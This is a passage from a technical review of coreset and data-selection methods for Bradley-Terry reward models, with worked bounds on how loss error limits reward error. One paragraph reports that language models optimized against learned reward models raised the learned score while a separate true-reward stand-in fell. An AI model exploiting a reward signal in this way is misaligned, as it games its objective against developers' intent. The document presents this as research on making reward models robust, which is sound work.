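4. Draw about 2/ε² items with probability proportional to these estimates, and weight them as in sensitivity sampling.

The method assumes that an item's loss differs from the loss at its center by at most Λ times the squared distance between them. (The theorem also allows other powers of the distance.) Let L be the pool's loss and Φ the sum of the squared distances from all items to their centers. With constant probability, the weighted loss of the sample differs from L by at most

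ε (L + 2ΛΦ).

The second term is small if the pool falls into k tight clusters and large if the items are spread out.

For ε = 0.1, the method needs 207 draws plus the k centers, regardless of the pool's size. The best coreset bound for a linear reward model with 4,096 features and μ = 4 was 1.6 million comparisons. On preference data, only the centers and sampled comparisons would need labels, so the method could save labels as well as computation.

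The sample can be this small because the guarantee covers only the loss function of the current model with its current parameters, and estimating a single total takes few labels. For example, suppose a reward model gives every comparison a margin of size 1 and the labels follow the model's predicted probabilities, so that each loss is either 0.313 or 1.313. A uniform sample of 58 labels then estimates the average loss with a standard error of 10 percent of that average.

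The theorem doesn't cover the new parameters that training produces. Axiotis and colleagues argue informally that a subset with typical losses should train a similar model, but this can fail badly. If a reward model scores every response 0, its loss is log 2 on every comparison. A single comparison with weight n then reproduces the pool's loss exactly, but it isn't enough to train a useful reward model.

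For linear regression, they do prove a bound that covers many parameter settings at once. It applies to parameters of limited size whose predictions at the cluster centers stay close to those of a preliminary fit. The sample size is then about d/ε², so it again depends on the number of features, d.

The measured gains over uniform sampling were small. Axiotis and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model with 77 million parameters on 1 percent of 4.6 million sentence pairs. Accuracy was 0.60 when their method selected the pairs, compared with 0.59 for a uniform sample and 0.70 for the full dataset. With 2,000 training images from each of three image datasets, the better of two versions of the method beat uniform sampling by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points.

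### Assumptions of other methods

An earlier method by Sener and Savarese (2018) is based on the k-center problem and picks k items so that no item in the pool is far from its nearest pick. Unlike the clustering theorem, their result concerns the model after retraining on the selected items. It assumes that labels are random, with probabilities that change smoothly across the embedding space, and that the retrained model has zero loss on the selected items.

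Preferences plausibly satisfy the condition on probabilities, since a small edit to a response should rarely change how many people prefer it. They don't satisfy the condition on training loss, because the Bradley-Terry loss is never zero and a model can get close to zero on noisy labels only by memorizing the errors.

The usual k-center algorithm repeatedly adds the item farthest from those already chosen, so it tends to collect outliers. In Axiotis and colleagues' test on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, its selections gave 76.9 percent accuracy, compared with 80.9 percent for a uniform sample.

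In June 2026, Cohen-Addad, Kunapuli and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Low-Rank Structure for Data Selection*, replaced clusters with k directions that capture most of the variation in the embeddings. Their method relies on two assumptions:

- Projecting an item onto the space spanned by those directions changes its loss by at most λ times the squared distance it moves.
- Within that space, an item's loss is roughly the sum of the losses at the k directions, each weighted by the square of the item's coordinate. A constant γ limits the error.

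About 1/ε² draws then estimate the pool's loss to within

ε (L + 2λΦₖ + γ‖D‖² + γkn ℓₘₐₓ),

where Φₖ is the sum of the squared distances from the items to the best k-dimensional space, ‖D‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all the embeddings, and ℓₘₐₓ is the largest loss. The abstract mentions only the Φₖ term. But n ℓₘₐₓ is at least L, so the last term is at least γk times the loss being estimated. With 100 directions, γ has to be below about 0.01 to keep this term smaller than L. The guarantee again covers a single loss function.

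Gradient matching looks for a weighted subset whose gradient is close to the full pool's, so that each training step on the subset resembles a step on all the data. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling*, explain that the formal goal is a close match over a set of parameter settings, but practical methods usually match the gradient only at the current parameters. The match gets worse as training proceeds, so developers have to select a new subset.

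These methods are also sensitive to wrong labels. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the margin in favor of the labeled winner. If a reward model correctly gives a pair a margin of 3, a wrong label produces a gradient about 20 times as large as a right one. Chang and Khanna report that when 20 to 50 percent of the labels in standard image datasets were wrong, many gradient-matching methods did much worse, some barely better than chance. Preference data fall within that range by the earlier rough estimate that one label in four goes against the better response.

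Chang and Khanna address this by comparing gradients averaged over small random changes to the parameters. This brings the subset's loss closer to the pool's near the current parameters, though not everywhere. On a dataset of sentence pairs with half the labels wrong, their method beat random sampling, the next best method, by 7 percentage points.

Calculating a gradient for every item also takes a lot of compute when the model has billions of parameters. In *GRACE*, Tang, Li and Chen (2026) reduce this by recomputing scores for only some items and passing the updates on to similar items. They tested this on math, biomedical and dialogue-summary data. They define a coreset only by its performance on a test set, so the definition includes no bound on the loss.

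### Similar pairs with opposite labels

Preference labels break the assumption that similar items have similar losses, because flipping a label changes the loss by the size of the margin. Suppose two comparisons have nearly the same prompt and responses, but annotators preferred opposite responses. If the embedding doesn't include the label, the distance between the two comparisons is close to zero. At a margin of 1, their losses still differ by about 1, which is more than any reasonable Λ allows at that distance.

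With noisy labels, this happens routinely, and it can make clustering worse than uniform sampling. In a pool of large, tight clusters where every true margin has size 1 and the current model predicts it correctly, each cluster has an average loss of 0.582, so there is no reason to sample some clusters more than others. But the method uses only the label at each center. It assigns a loss of 1.313 to 27 percent of the clusters and 0.313 to the rest, so it samples items in the first group about four times as often. The estimate of the pool's loss is still right on average, but it takes 2.3 times as many draws as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

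A developer can avoid this problem by including the label in the embedding, for example by always subtracting the rejected response's features from the preferred response's. Similar comparisons with opposite labels are then far apart. For a linear score, the losses of two comparisons differ by at most ‖θ‖ times the distance between their vectors, so a smoothness condition holds. But the developer needs every label before clustering, so the method saves only computation.

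Even with this embedding, the low-rank method predicts the same loss for both labels, because flipping a label turns z into −z, which leaves the squares of its coordinates unchanged. As a result, γ has to be large enough to cover the difference.

Gradient matching can distinguish the two labels. At margin 0, both labels give the same loss, log 2, but their gradients point in opposite directions. Gradient matching too requires the labels in advance.

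### Pruning labeled preference data

Researchers have also pruned preference datasets without trying to bound the loss. Most train a language model on the subset with DPO and test it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions. A GPT-4 judge compares the model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and a length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

Many of these experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts with automatically scored responses. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) selected 6,000 of its comparisons using two margins. The first came from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. The second was an implicit margin, the difference in log(π/π₀) between the two responses under a small language model that they had trained with DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons. They combined the two margins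 and kept the comparisons on which both most strongly supported the label.

Two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher length-controlled win rates when trained on subsets of UltraFeedback, or of a variant with new responses, than when trained on the corresponding full dataset. The gains ranged from 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points across the four comparisons. The method saves training time but still needs labels for the whole dataset, because the signs of the margins depend on them.

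A smaller test showed how much some comparisons can harm a model. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and measured its win rate on an earlier version of AlpacaEval. The win rate was 82.9 percent with a random subset, 91.7 percent with the combined method, and 25.8 percent with the comparisons whose labels the existing reward model most strongly contradicted.

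The selected comparisons are not a coreset in the strict sense, because the method deliberately changes the loss. In the earlier pool of five comparisons, a scoring model that has learned to favor length would contradict the one label for a shorter response, so margin selection would drop that comparison. Training on the other four would then push the weight on length up without limit, whereas fitting the full pool would give a weight of log 4. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that selecting large margins inflates the parameters. They argue that this inflation offsets the shrinkage that noise causes, and they recommend limiting it with regularization or early stopping.

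In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested similar selection on reward models using HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons of dialogues for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on all the labels in their training set, ranked the comparisons by the absolute difference between the model's scores for the two dialogues, then retrained on those with the largest differences. This also doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, and the extra round of training uses up some of the computation saved by training on fewer comparisons.

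The new reward models were about as accurate on test comparisons as those trained on random subsets of the same size. They did better on what the paper calls calibrated accuracy, the average of σ(margin) over the test comparisons. With accuracy nearly unchanged, this mostly means their margins were larger. Language models optimized against these reward models nevertheless did better. For three base models, the best subsets contained 40 to 60 percent of the data. Compared with using all the data, these subsets raised the win rate over the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4, by 5 to 11 points.

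The paper's theoretical explanation doesn't support dropping comparisons with small differences. It measures the squared gap between the loss on one binary label and the expected loss over many labels. For a comparison with margin t and preference probability p = σ(t), this squared gap is (1 − p)²t². It is zero at t = 0, peaks at a margin of about 1.3, and then falls. The published formula doesn't show this pattern because it averages (1 − p)² and t² separately, as if they were independent.

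Label errors are a more likely explanation. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the comparisons 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's label 83 percent of the time in the fifth of the sample with the largest score differences, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, did the reverse and kept the 10 percent of comparisons with the smallest implicit margins. They computed the margins using a preference-trained language model and its version from before that training. Like the other two methods, theirs requires labels for all the comparisons. They argue that the DPO gradient for a comparison with margin m is proportional to σ(−m), so comparisons with small margins affect training more.

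Reward models trained on small-margin subsets of four datasets were tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The small-margin subsets beat random subsets on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points in overall score. They beat the full data on one dataset and fell short on the other three by 0.4 to 2.2 points. When used for DPO, the small-margin subsets gave higher win rates than the full data in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 2.7 points.

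Qi and colleagues rank comparisons by signed margin, so the subset starts with those whose labels disagree most strongly with the scoring model. Suppose the scoring model is accurate and 5 percent of labels are backwards in a pool of otherwise clear preferences. All the backwards labels have negative margins and make up half of the 10 percent subset. Deng and colleagues found that such subsets do serious damage, while Qi and colleagues found that theirs helped. The two groups used different scoring models, which may partly explain the conflict, but neither paper resolves it.

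### Selecting before labeling

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a method that could reduce the number of labels needed. For each prompt, they sample five responses from the language model, score them with an existing reward model, and compute the predicted preference probability p for every pair. The preference variance is the average of (p − ½)² over these pairs. It is zero if all the responses have the same score and can't exceed 0.25.

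The size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is provably at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. Prompts with low variance therefore can't contribute much to training. Since this is only an upper bound, prompts with high variance may not contribute much either.

In most of the experiments, the reward model also supplied the labels. Llama-3.1-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 36.2 percent when trained on the half of the UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, versus 34.9 percent when trained on a random half. For a Mistral model, the difference was only 0.2 points.

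Guo and colleagues also trained on the 10 percent of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, using the dataset's original labels, and again got better results than with the full dataset. They describe these labels as human annotations, but Qi and colleagues classify UltraFeedback as synthetic. If people had labeled the data at $1.30 per comparison, skipping 54,000 of 60,000 labels would have saved about $70,000. However, Guo and colleagues don't report results for a random 10 percent subset in this test, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the selection. The method also needs a reward model already trained on other preference labels.

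The table below compares the four methods. Win rates are comparable only within a row, because the papers used different models and tests. The row for Lin and colleagues gives the best Llama-2-7B result for each type of subset.

| Method | Data kept | Selected subset | Full data | Random subset | Labels needed before selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 10% of UltraFeedback | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12.3% | All |
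| Qi and colleagues | 10% of UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.5% | All |
| Lin and colleagues | 60% of HH-RLHF | 89.8% | 80.1% | 80.5% | All |
| Guo and colleagues | 10% of UltraFeedback | 34.3% | 32.5% | Not reported | None, given a reward model |

High preference variance also means the reward model is already confident about most of the labels. By the formula for variance, the average of p(1 − p) over the sampled pairs equals ¼ minus the preference variance. At the maximum variance of 0.25, the reward model is certain of every label. If its predictions are right, collecting those labels gives the language model clear examples but teaches the developer little about people's preferences.

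*AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) selects responses instead of comparisons. It generates 32 responses for each UltraFeedback prompt, scores them all with an existing reward model, and trains the language model to favor the best response over several others. The version it calls a coreset groups the responses into clusters and takes the worst response from each one. This version had a length-controlled win rate of 52.4 percent, compared with 50.8 percent for taking the lowest-scoring responses overall and 47.6 percent for a baseline that compared only the best response with the worst.

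This result supports training on a variety of bad responses, but the method doesn't reduce labeling, since the reward model scores every response before selection. The "coreset" has no weights and doesn't approximate a loss. The method's theory assumes that when training reduces one response's probability to zero, the probability of any other response is at most a constant times its distance from that one. For long texts, this limit hardly matters, because the probability of any one response is already extremely small.

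### Easy and hard comparisons

These results conflict on whether easy comparisons (large margins) or hard ones (small margins) are better for training. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) supports easy ones. It ranks comparisons by validation loss, which requires labels, and trains four language models on two datasets with DPO. All four did better when training left out the hard comparisons. Sorting the remaining comparisons from easiest to hardest made little difference, so the benefit came from the exclusion. Hard comparisons did more damage on the dataset known to contain more wrong labels. The paper also reports that the difficulty a model can handle depends on its capacity.

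In these experiments, a small or negative margin could mean a close preference, a wrong label, or a mistake by the scoring model. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues separated difficulty from these other causes by assuming access to a reward model that gives the true scores. Easier pairs consistently worked better for training reward models, for DPO, and for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The advantage was largest for small models and persisted when the researchers added noise to the scores. Training on the easiest 20 percent often matched or beat training on the full dataset and cut training compute by a factor of five. A developer without the true scores would first need a good reward model, so the result doesn't show how to train one from few labels.

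A reward model with one feature shows why neither the easiest nor the hardest comparisons are always the best to label. Let z be the difference in that feature between two responses, so the margin is t = θz. A label's information about θ is p(1 − p)z², which is proportional to p(1 − p)t². If t is zero because the responses don't differ in the feature, the label gives no information about θ. If t is very large, the label is almost certain in advance. The information peaks at a margin of about 2.4 and falls to a fifth of that peak at a margin of 6. Easier comparisons are therefore more informative when most margins in a pool are around 1, as they probably are for noisy human preferences, while harder ones are more informative when most preferences are very clear.

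A comparison's difficulty also depends on which model is used to measure it. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the margins from their reward model and the implicit margins from DPO. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, report that the two kinds of margin often lead to opposite judgments about the same data, and they propose a measure that combines them. For example, if a preference is clear but the language model in training hasn't learned it yet, the comparison can have a large margin under a good reward model, which makes it look easy, and a small margin under the language model, which makes it look hard.

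## How much reward error a small loss error allows

Strict coresets are useful only for reward models with fixed features, so this section uses the linear model to examine what a bound on the loss implies for the reward. When preferences are noisy, most of the Bradley-Terry loss comes from randomness in the labels and would remain even if every score were correct. Learning the correct scores therefore lowers the loss only modestly, and an error of a few percent of the loss can cancel much of that reduction.

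### When a constant reward satisfies the bound

The coreset guarantee limits the fitted model's loss on the pool to (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the lowest possible loss. When every true margin has size 1, ε must be below about 0.087 for this bound to rule out a model that gives every response the same reward. The threshold depends on how consistent the labels are.

Suppose annotators pick the better response 75 percent of the time on every pair, roughly the rate estimated earlier for human labels. The best possible loss per comparison is then

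−0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 = 0.562.

The constant reward's loss, 0.693, is 1.233 times as large, and (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) reaches 1.233 at ε = 0.104. For any larger ε, the loss bound alone does not rule out a reward model that has learned nothing.

| Labels favoring the better response | Best loss | Largest ε that excludes a constant reward |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.647 | 0.034 |
| 75% | 0.562 | 0.104 |
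| 90% | 0.325 | 0.361 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.850 |

For weak preferences, the threshold is roughly one-eleventh of the square of the true margin. Halving the margin divides the permitted ε by four. Since coreset sizes grow with 1/ε², this multiplies the number of comparisons by about 16. With 50 features, the size dμ/ε² is about 14,000 comparisons at a 75 percent preference rate and 80,000 at 65 percent, before including constants and logarithmic factors.

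### From loss to margins

Excluding a constant reward is a weak guarantee. The curvature of the loss gives a stronger one by limiting how far the learned margins can be from those of the pool's best fit.

The second derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the margin t is σ(t)σ(−t), the same p(1 − p) that measures the information in a label. At margin 2 it is 0.105. Let θ* be the pool's best fit, θ′ the coreset's fit, and eᵢ = zᵢ·(θ′ − θ*) the resulting change in the margin of comparison i. Suppose the developer restricts the parameters so that no margin in the pool exceeds 2 in size. The curvature is then at least 0.105 all the way from θ* to θ′. The loss has no downward slope at θ* in any permitted direction, so

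average loss at θ′ − average loss at θ* ≥ ½ × 0.105 × (average of eᵢ²).

With ε = 0.05, the excess loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ε) = 10.5 percent of the best loss, or 0.0592 when the best loss is 0.562. If the loss has a curvature of at least 0.105, the root-mean-square margin error is then at most √(2 × 0.0592/0.105), or about 1.06.

The true margin in this example is log 3, or 1.10, so a constant reward would have a margin error of 1.10. An ε of 0.05 excludes the constant reward, but the guarantee still permits a margin error nearly that large.

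The next table gives the same bound for other values of ε and other limits on the margins.

| Largest permitted margin | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 4.22 | 1.85 | 0.58 |

The margin error shrinks only with the square root of ε, so reducing it to 0.15 takes ε = 0.001. With 50 features and a μ of 3, dμ/ε² is then 150 million comparisons. The bound also gets worse quickly as the permitted margins grow. *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons* (2022) similarly observes that the likelihood has very little convexity when the gap between two scores is very large.

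### Directions the pool barely covers

The limit of 1.06 is an average over the pool. For a particular new pair whose responses have feature difference v, the error in the margin is at most

(root-mean-square error on the pool) × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), where Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the pool.

Suppose the responses in every pair in the pool differ by one unit in length and 0.1 units in politeness, and the longer response is more polite in half of the pairs. A mistake in the weight on politeness then changes each margin in the pool by only a tenth as much. The square-root factor is 10 for a new pair that differs by one unit in politeness and not in length, so its margin could be wrong by up to 10.6.

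For a pair in the pool, the factor is √(nhᵢ), where hᵢ is the pair's leverage score. Leverage scores average d/n when the pool covers every direction, so a typical factor is about √d, or about 7 for 50 features and 64 for 4,096. A pair with a leverage score of 1, such as the only comparison connecting two clusters of responses, has a factor of √n. The loss alone hardly constrains that pair's margin, and only the developer's limit on margins keeps the error finite.

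Statistical bounds on reward error have the same weakness. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) measures the error of a linear reward model by its average squared effect on margins in the data. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses an equivalent measure for items with separate scores, based on the graph of which items annotators compared. In both cases, the measured error can be small even when the actual error is large in a direction that few comparisons test.

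### Why the bound is pessimistic

The calculation above uses the smallest curvature anywhere in the permitted range. Computing the loss exactly for the example lowers the largest possible error from 1.06 to 0.86. The error reaches 0.86 when the fit raises every margin from 1.10 to about 1.96, which leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged.

Some of the pessimism also comes from using the coreset guarantee at only two parameter settings, θ* and θ′, when it holds at all of them. Suppose every pair in a pool of n differs by one unit of length, and annotators prefer the longer response three times out of four. Let W₊ be the coreset's total weight on labels favoring the longer response and W₋ its weight on the others. At very large θ, nearly all the loss comes from labels favoring the shorter response, so W₋ must be within a factor of 1 ± ε of n/4. At very negative θ, W₊ must likewise be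 within a factor of 1 ± ε of 3n/4. The coreset's fit, log(W₊/W₋), can therefore differ from the full pool's fit, log 3, by at most log((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)), or 0.10 for ε = 0.05.

That is about a tenth of the earlier bound. In this pool, no coreset with ε below 0.5 can produce a constant reward, whereas the bound on the loss rules one out only for ε below 0.104. With many features, the directions interact and the calculation is more complicated, but the example shows how much information the two-point argument leaves out.

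For a random sample, one can instead analyze the fit near θ*. By chance, a sample of m comparisons contains slightly too many labels in favor of some features, so its loss has a small slope at θ*. The fit moves until the curvature cancels that slope. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and every pair has the same probability p that the better response wins, the average squared margin error is approximately

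d / (m p(1 − p)).

With d = 50 features, p = 0.75 and a uniform sample of m = 20,000, this gives a root-mean-square error of 0.115. The expected excess loss per comparison is d/(2m), about 0.2 percent of the best loss, whereas a coreset with ε = 0.05 guarantees only that the excess is at most 10.5 percent. The error is proportional to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many labels instead of 16 times as many.

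Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this result for finite samples, with the error measured from the true parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared margin error is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²m), provided the data cover every direction. Here γ is the smallest curvature, which is 0.105 for margins up to 2, so the bound multiplies d/m by about 91, compared with 5.3 for the approximation near the optimum. Both results assume that labels are random draws from a Bradley-Terry model with the chosen features. A coreset theorem does not assume this, which is partly why its conclusions are weaker.

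### What remains at ε = 0

A perfect coreset has the same loss as the pool at every parameter setting, so it gives the same fit. That fit can still be wrong in several ways.

| Source of error | What differs | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | The fit to the kept comparisons and the fit to the whole pool | A smaller ε |
| Label noise | The fit to the pool and the fit to unlimited labels on the same kinds of pairs | More labels in the pool |
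| Wrong preference model | The fit to unlimited labels and the true rewards | A better model of how annotators choose |
| New responses | The average error on the pool and the error on later pairs | Comparisons that cover the new directions |

A coreset theorem limits only the first of these errors. For a pool of 100,000 comparisons with 50 features and p = 0.75, the approximation near the optimum puts the error of the full pool's own fit at about 0.05. Training on a uniform sample of 20,000 of these comparisons adds an error of 0.10, which is larger than the error from noise already in the pool. The squares of the two errors add, so the combined error is 0.115.

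With 4,096 features, even the reward model fit to all 100,000 labels has an error of about 0.47, more than two fifths of the true margin. Making ε smaller cannot reduce this error, because it only brings the coreset's result closer to a model that fits much of the noise in the labels. The developer would do better to collect more labels or use fewer features.

When labels are scarce, most of the pool is unlabeled, so the fit to the full pool is hypothetical. For a developer who buys 20,000 labels, the distance from the true reward matters more than the distance from the fit that 100,000 noisy labels would have given. By this approximation, the distance from the true reward is 0.115 whether the unlabeled pool contains 100,000 pairs or a million.

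### When the preference model is wrong

More labels eventually remove label noise, but they do not correct a wrong preference model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies a case where annotators notice some differences between responses more easily than others. The log-odds of a label are then the true reward difference multiplied by an attention factor that varies from pair to pair, plus a term for habits such as favoring the first response shown. Two responses may get evenly split labels because they are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few annotators notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

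Detecting a hidden difference takes many labels. If two responses differ in reward by δ and the attention factor is β, telling which is better takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels, so cutting β to a tenth multiplies the number of labels by 100.

Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily see why B beats C but barely notice the other differences. At one of the preference strengths Xing considers, they prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent, and B to C 88 percent. In each pair, the majority prefers the better response. Yet if the data contain equal numbers of each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, even with unlimited labels.

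A theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why. When a policy π independently generates both responses in each comparison and labels are unlimited, the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average probability of beating a response drawn from π. It may not reproduce the win probability for any particular pair. In Xing's example, B wins 64 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent, because B beats C so easily and so often.

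Munos and colleagues also prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce the preferences exactly, the fit depends on π, the policy that generates the responses. Another policy that generates the same responses in different proportions would lead to a different reward model, even with the same preferences.

### What dropping the weights changes

This is why the weights in a coreset matter. Suppose the policy generates A and B each three times as often as C. Comparisons of A with B are then three times as common as either other comparison. A still wins 60 percent of its comparisons, but B now wins only 52 percent because it is compared with A more often. The Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward 0.18 higher than B's.

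Suppose a developer samples this pool by leverage score. A comparison involving C has twice the leverage of one between A and B because it is rarer in the pool, so comparisons of A with B are only 1.5 times as common in the sample as each of the other kinds. Coreset weights restore the original ratio of three to one. Without them, A's lead shrinks to about 0.01. In an unweighted sample with equal numbers of each pair, B leads by 0.12.

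Disagreement between annotators can cause the same problem even when all of them are attentive. Munos and colleagues describe three people, each with a consistent ranking of three responses, whose majority preferences form a cycle. Two thirds prefer the first response to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. With equal numbers of each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so a constant reward is the correct solution to the training problem here. If comparisons of the first and second responses are three times as common as the others, that imbalance alone makes the fit rank the first response highest and the second lowest, about 0.4 apart.

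If the Bradley-Terry model is right and the developer chose the pairs without seeing labels, the weights matter much less, because the label on each chosen pair still follows the same model. With enough labels and pairs that cover every direction, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same scores. Unweighted training is also usually less noisy, because no single label counts for several. But if the developer used labels to choose the pairs, dropping the weights can distort the scores. In the earlier pool of five comparisons, it erased the preference for longer responses.

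Keeping the weights doesn't correct a wrong preference model either. The weights reproduce the mixture of pairs in the pool, which depends on which language model wrote the responses. Real preferences seem to depart from the preference model. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, Xing finds circular patterns larger than sampling noise can explain.

A November 2026 experiment shows how large the effect of a wrong model can be. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a cube past an obstacle. They found the true probabilities of the 12 possible outcomes by simulating 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. On new layouts, the model's estimate of the probability of a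 dangerous outcome was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

Training then continued with comparisons, in which a judge who knew what had happened picked the closer of two described outcomes. The judge was always truthful, but these comparisons reward resemblance to what happened rather than likelihood, so an outcome that never occurs can beat one that does. Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 simulations for that situation had produced.

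Shi and colleagues used between 16 and 1,024 comparisons per situation and also trained on the exact expected feedback, equivalent to unlimited comparisons. More data did not remove the distortion, because the objective's optimum puts an average of 37.9 points on those outcomes. The distortion recurred under five rules for choosing which outcomes to compare. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule put at most 1.4 points there, so the preference model caused the distortion, not the labels. A perfect coreset of this feedback would have reproduced the whole distortion.

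### Preference probabilities and rewards in neural models

The curvature argument is about margins, so it also works when comparing a neural network with the true reward. Small reward errors always mean small errors in predicted preferences. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the slope of σ never exceeds ¼, so a margin error of 1 changes the predicted probability by at most 0.25.

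A small loss error doesn't guarantee a small reward error for every pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) bounds the error of a neural network's predicted probabilities, assuming a smooth true reward and training that comes close to the lowest possible loss. Dividing by p(1 − p), where p lies between the true and predicted probabilities, converts this into a bound on the error in reward differences. The divisor is small when p is near 0 or 1, so the same probability error can then mean a much larger reward error. Predicting 0.74 when the true probability is 0.75 makes the reward difference wrong by 0.05, while predicting 0.989 when it is 0.999 makes it wrong by 2.4. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between responses with fairly similar rewards, and their bound covers a large part of the space of possible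 pairs but not all of it.

They also argue that many uses of a reward model require only a correct ranking of responses, so inflated margins would do no harm there. But their theorem about rankings requires the model to disagree with fewer than 15 percent of the labels. If one label in four favors the worse response, no reward model can meet that condition on fresh labels, even one that ranks responses perfectly.

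*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) divides the excess loss of a neural reward model into two parts. One comes from having a finite number of labels, and the other from the network's inability to represent the true reward exactly. A larger network reduces the representation error but increases the error from limited labels. Luo, Ge and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 10 input variables and 16,384 training comparisons, using networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters. As the networks grew, choices based on the learned reward improved, stayed about equally good over a wide range of sizes, and then got worse.

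Luo and colleagues convert excess loss to reward error by dividing by the smallest curvature and by a measure of coverage, which approaches zero if annotators rarely compare some response with the others. They note that without a coverage condition, the learned reward may not approach the true one even as excess loss approaches zero.

The bound on the squared reward error shrinks in proportion to N^(−β/(d + 2β)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of input dimensions and β is the smoothness of the true reward. With β = 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons for 10 input dimensions and 2²⁰⁵⁰ times as many for 4,096. A useful bound for language models would have to rely on simpler structure in the data, such as rewards that depend on only a few directions in the input space.

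None of these bounds covers prompts or responses that differ systematically from the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one preference dataset, then used them to optimize a language model on prompts from another, with a separate reward model standing in for the true reward. They tested two published methods for making reward models harder to exploit. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, one method failed under best-of-N selection and the other under reinforcement learning. In both cases, the learned model's score rose while the separate model's score fell. With reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter base, the separate model's score did not clearly decline in the same kind of test.

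## Experimental design aimed at the reward itself

A coreset keeps the training loss accurate, but an accurate loss bounds the reward error only loosely. Experimental design, an older branch of statistics, targets the reward error directly by choosing the comparisons whose labels will determine the reward model's parameters most precisely. It can choose them before any labels are collected, but it assumes that the preference model is correct.

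### Information and D-optimal design

For a linear reward model, the information matrix of m labeled comparisons is

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the true probability that the first response in comparison i wins. If the labels are independent draws from the Bradley-Terry model and m is large compared with the number of features d, the fitted parameters are roughly normally distributed around the true ones, with covariance H⁻¹. For a pair with feature difference v, the estimated margin then has variance vᵀH⁻¹v.

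In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) conclude from this formula that the two responses in a pair should differ a lot in their features, and that it should be uncertain which one will be preferred. They compare a one-sided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of H. This minimizes the volume of the confidence region for θ, which is proportional to one over the square root of that determinant.

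Since pᵢ depends on the unknown θ, the simplest version treats pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) as equal for all pairs, so the design depends only on features. This does little harm when preferences are noisy, because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) varies little among pairs with small margins.

Let πᵢ be the share of labels that the design assigns to pair i, and let V = Σ πᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ. The leverage of a pair under the design is zᵢᵀV⁻¹zᵢ. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the shares that maximize the determinant of V also minimize the largest leverage in the pool, and that the minimum is d.

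The proof uses the average of the leverages weighted by the shares, which is the trace of V⁻¹V and so equals d for every design. The largest leverage therefore can't be less than d. The derivative of log det V with respect to πᵢ is the leverage of pair i, so moving labels to a pair with leverage above d would increase the determinant. When the determinant is at its maximum, no pair can have leverage above d.

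Suppose d = 50, the developer buys m = 5,000 labels, and every pair in the pool has a 75 percent chance that the better response wins. The variance of any pair's estimated margin is then at most

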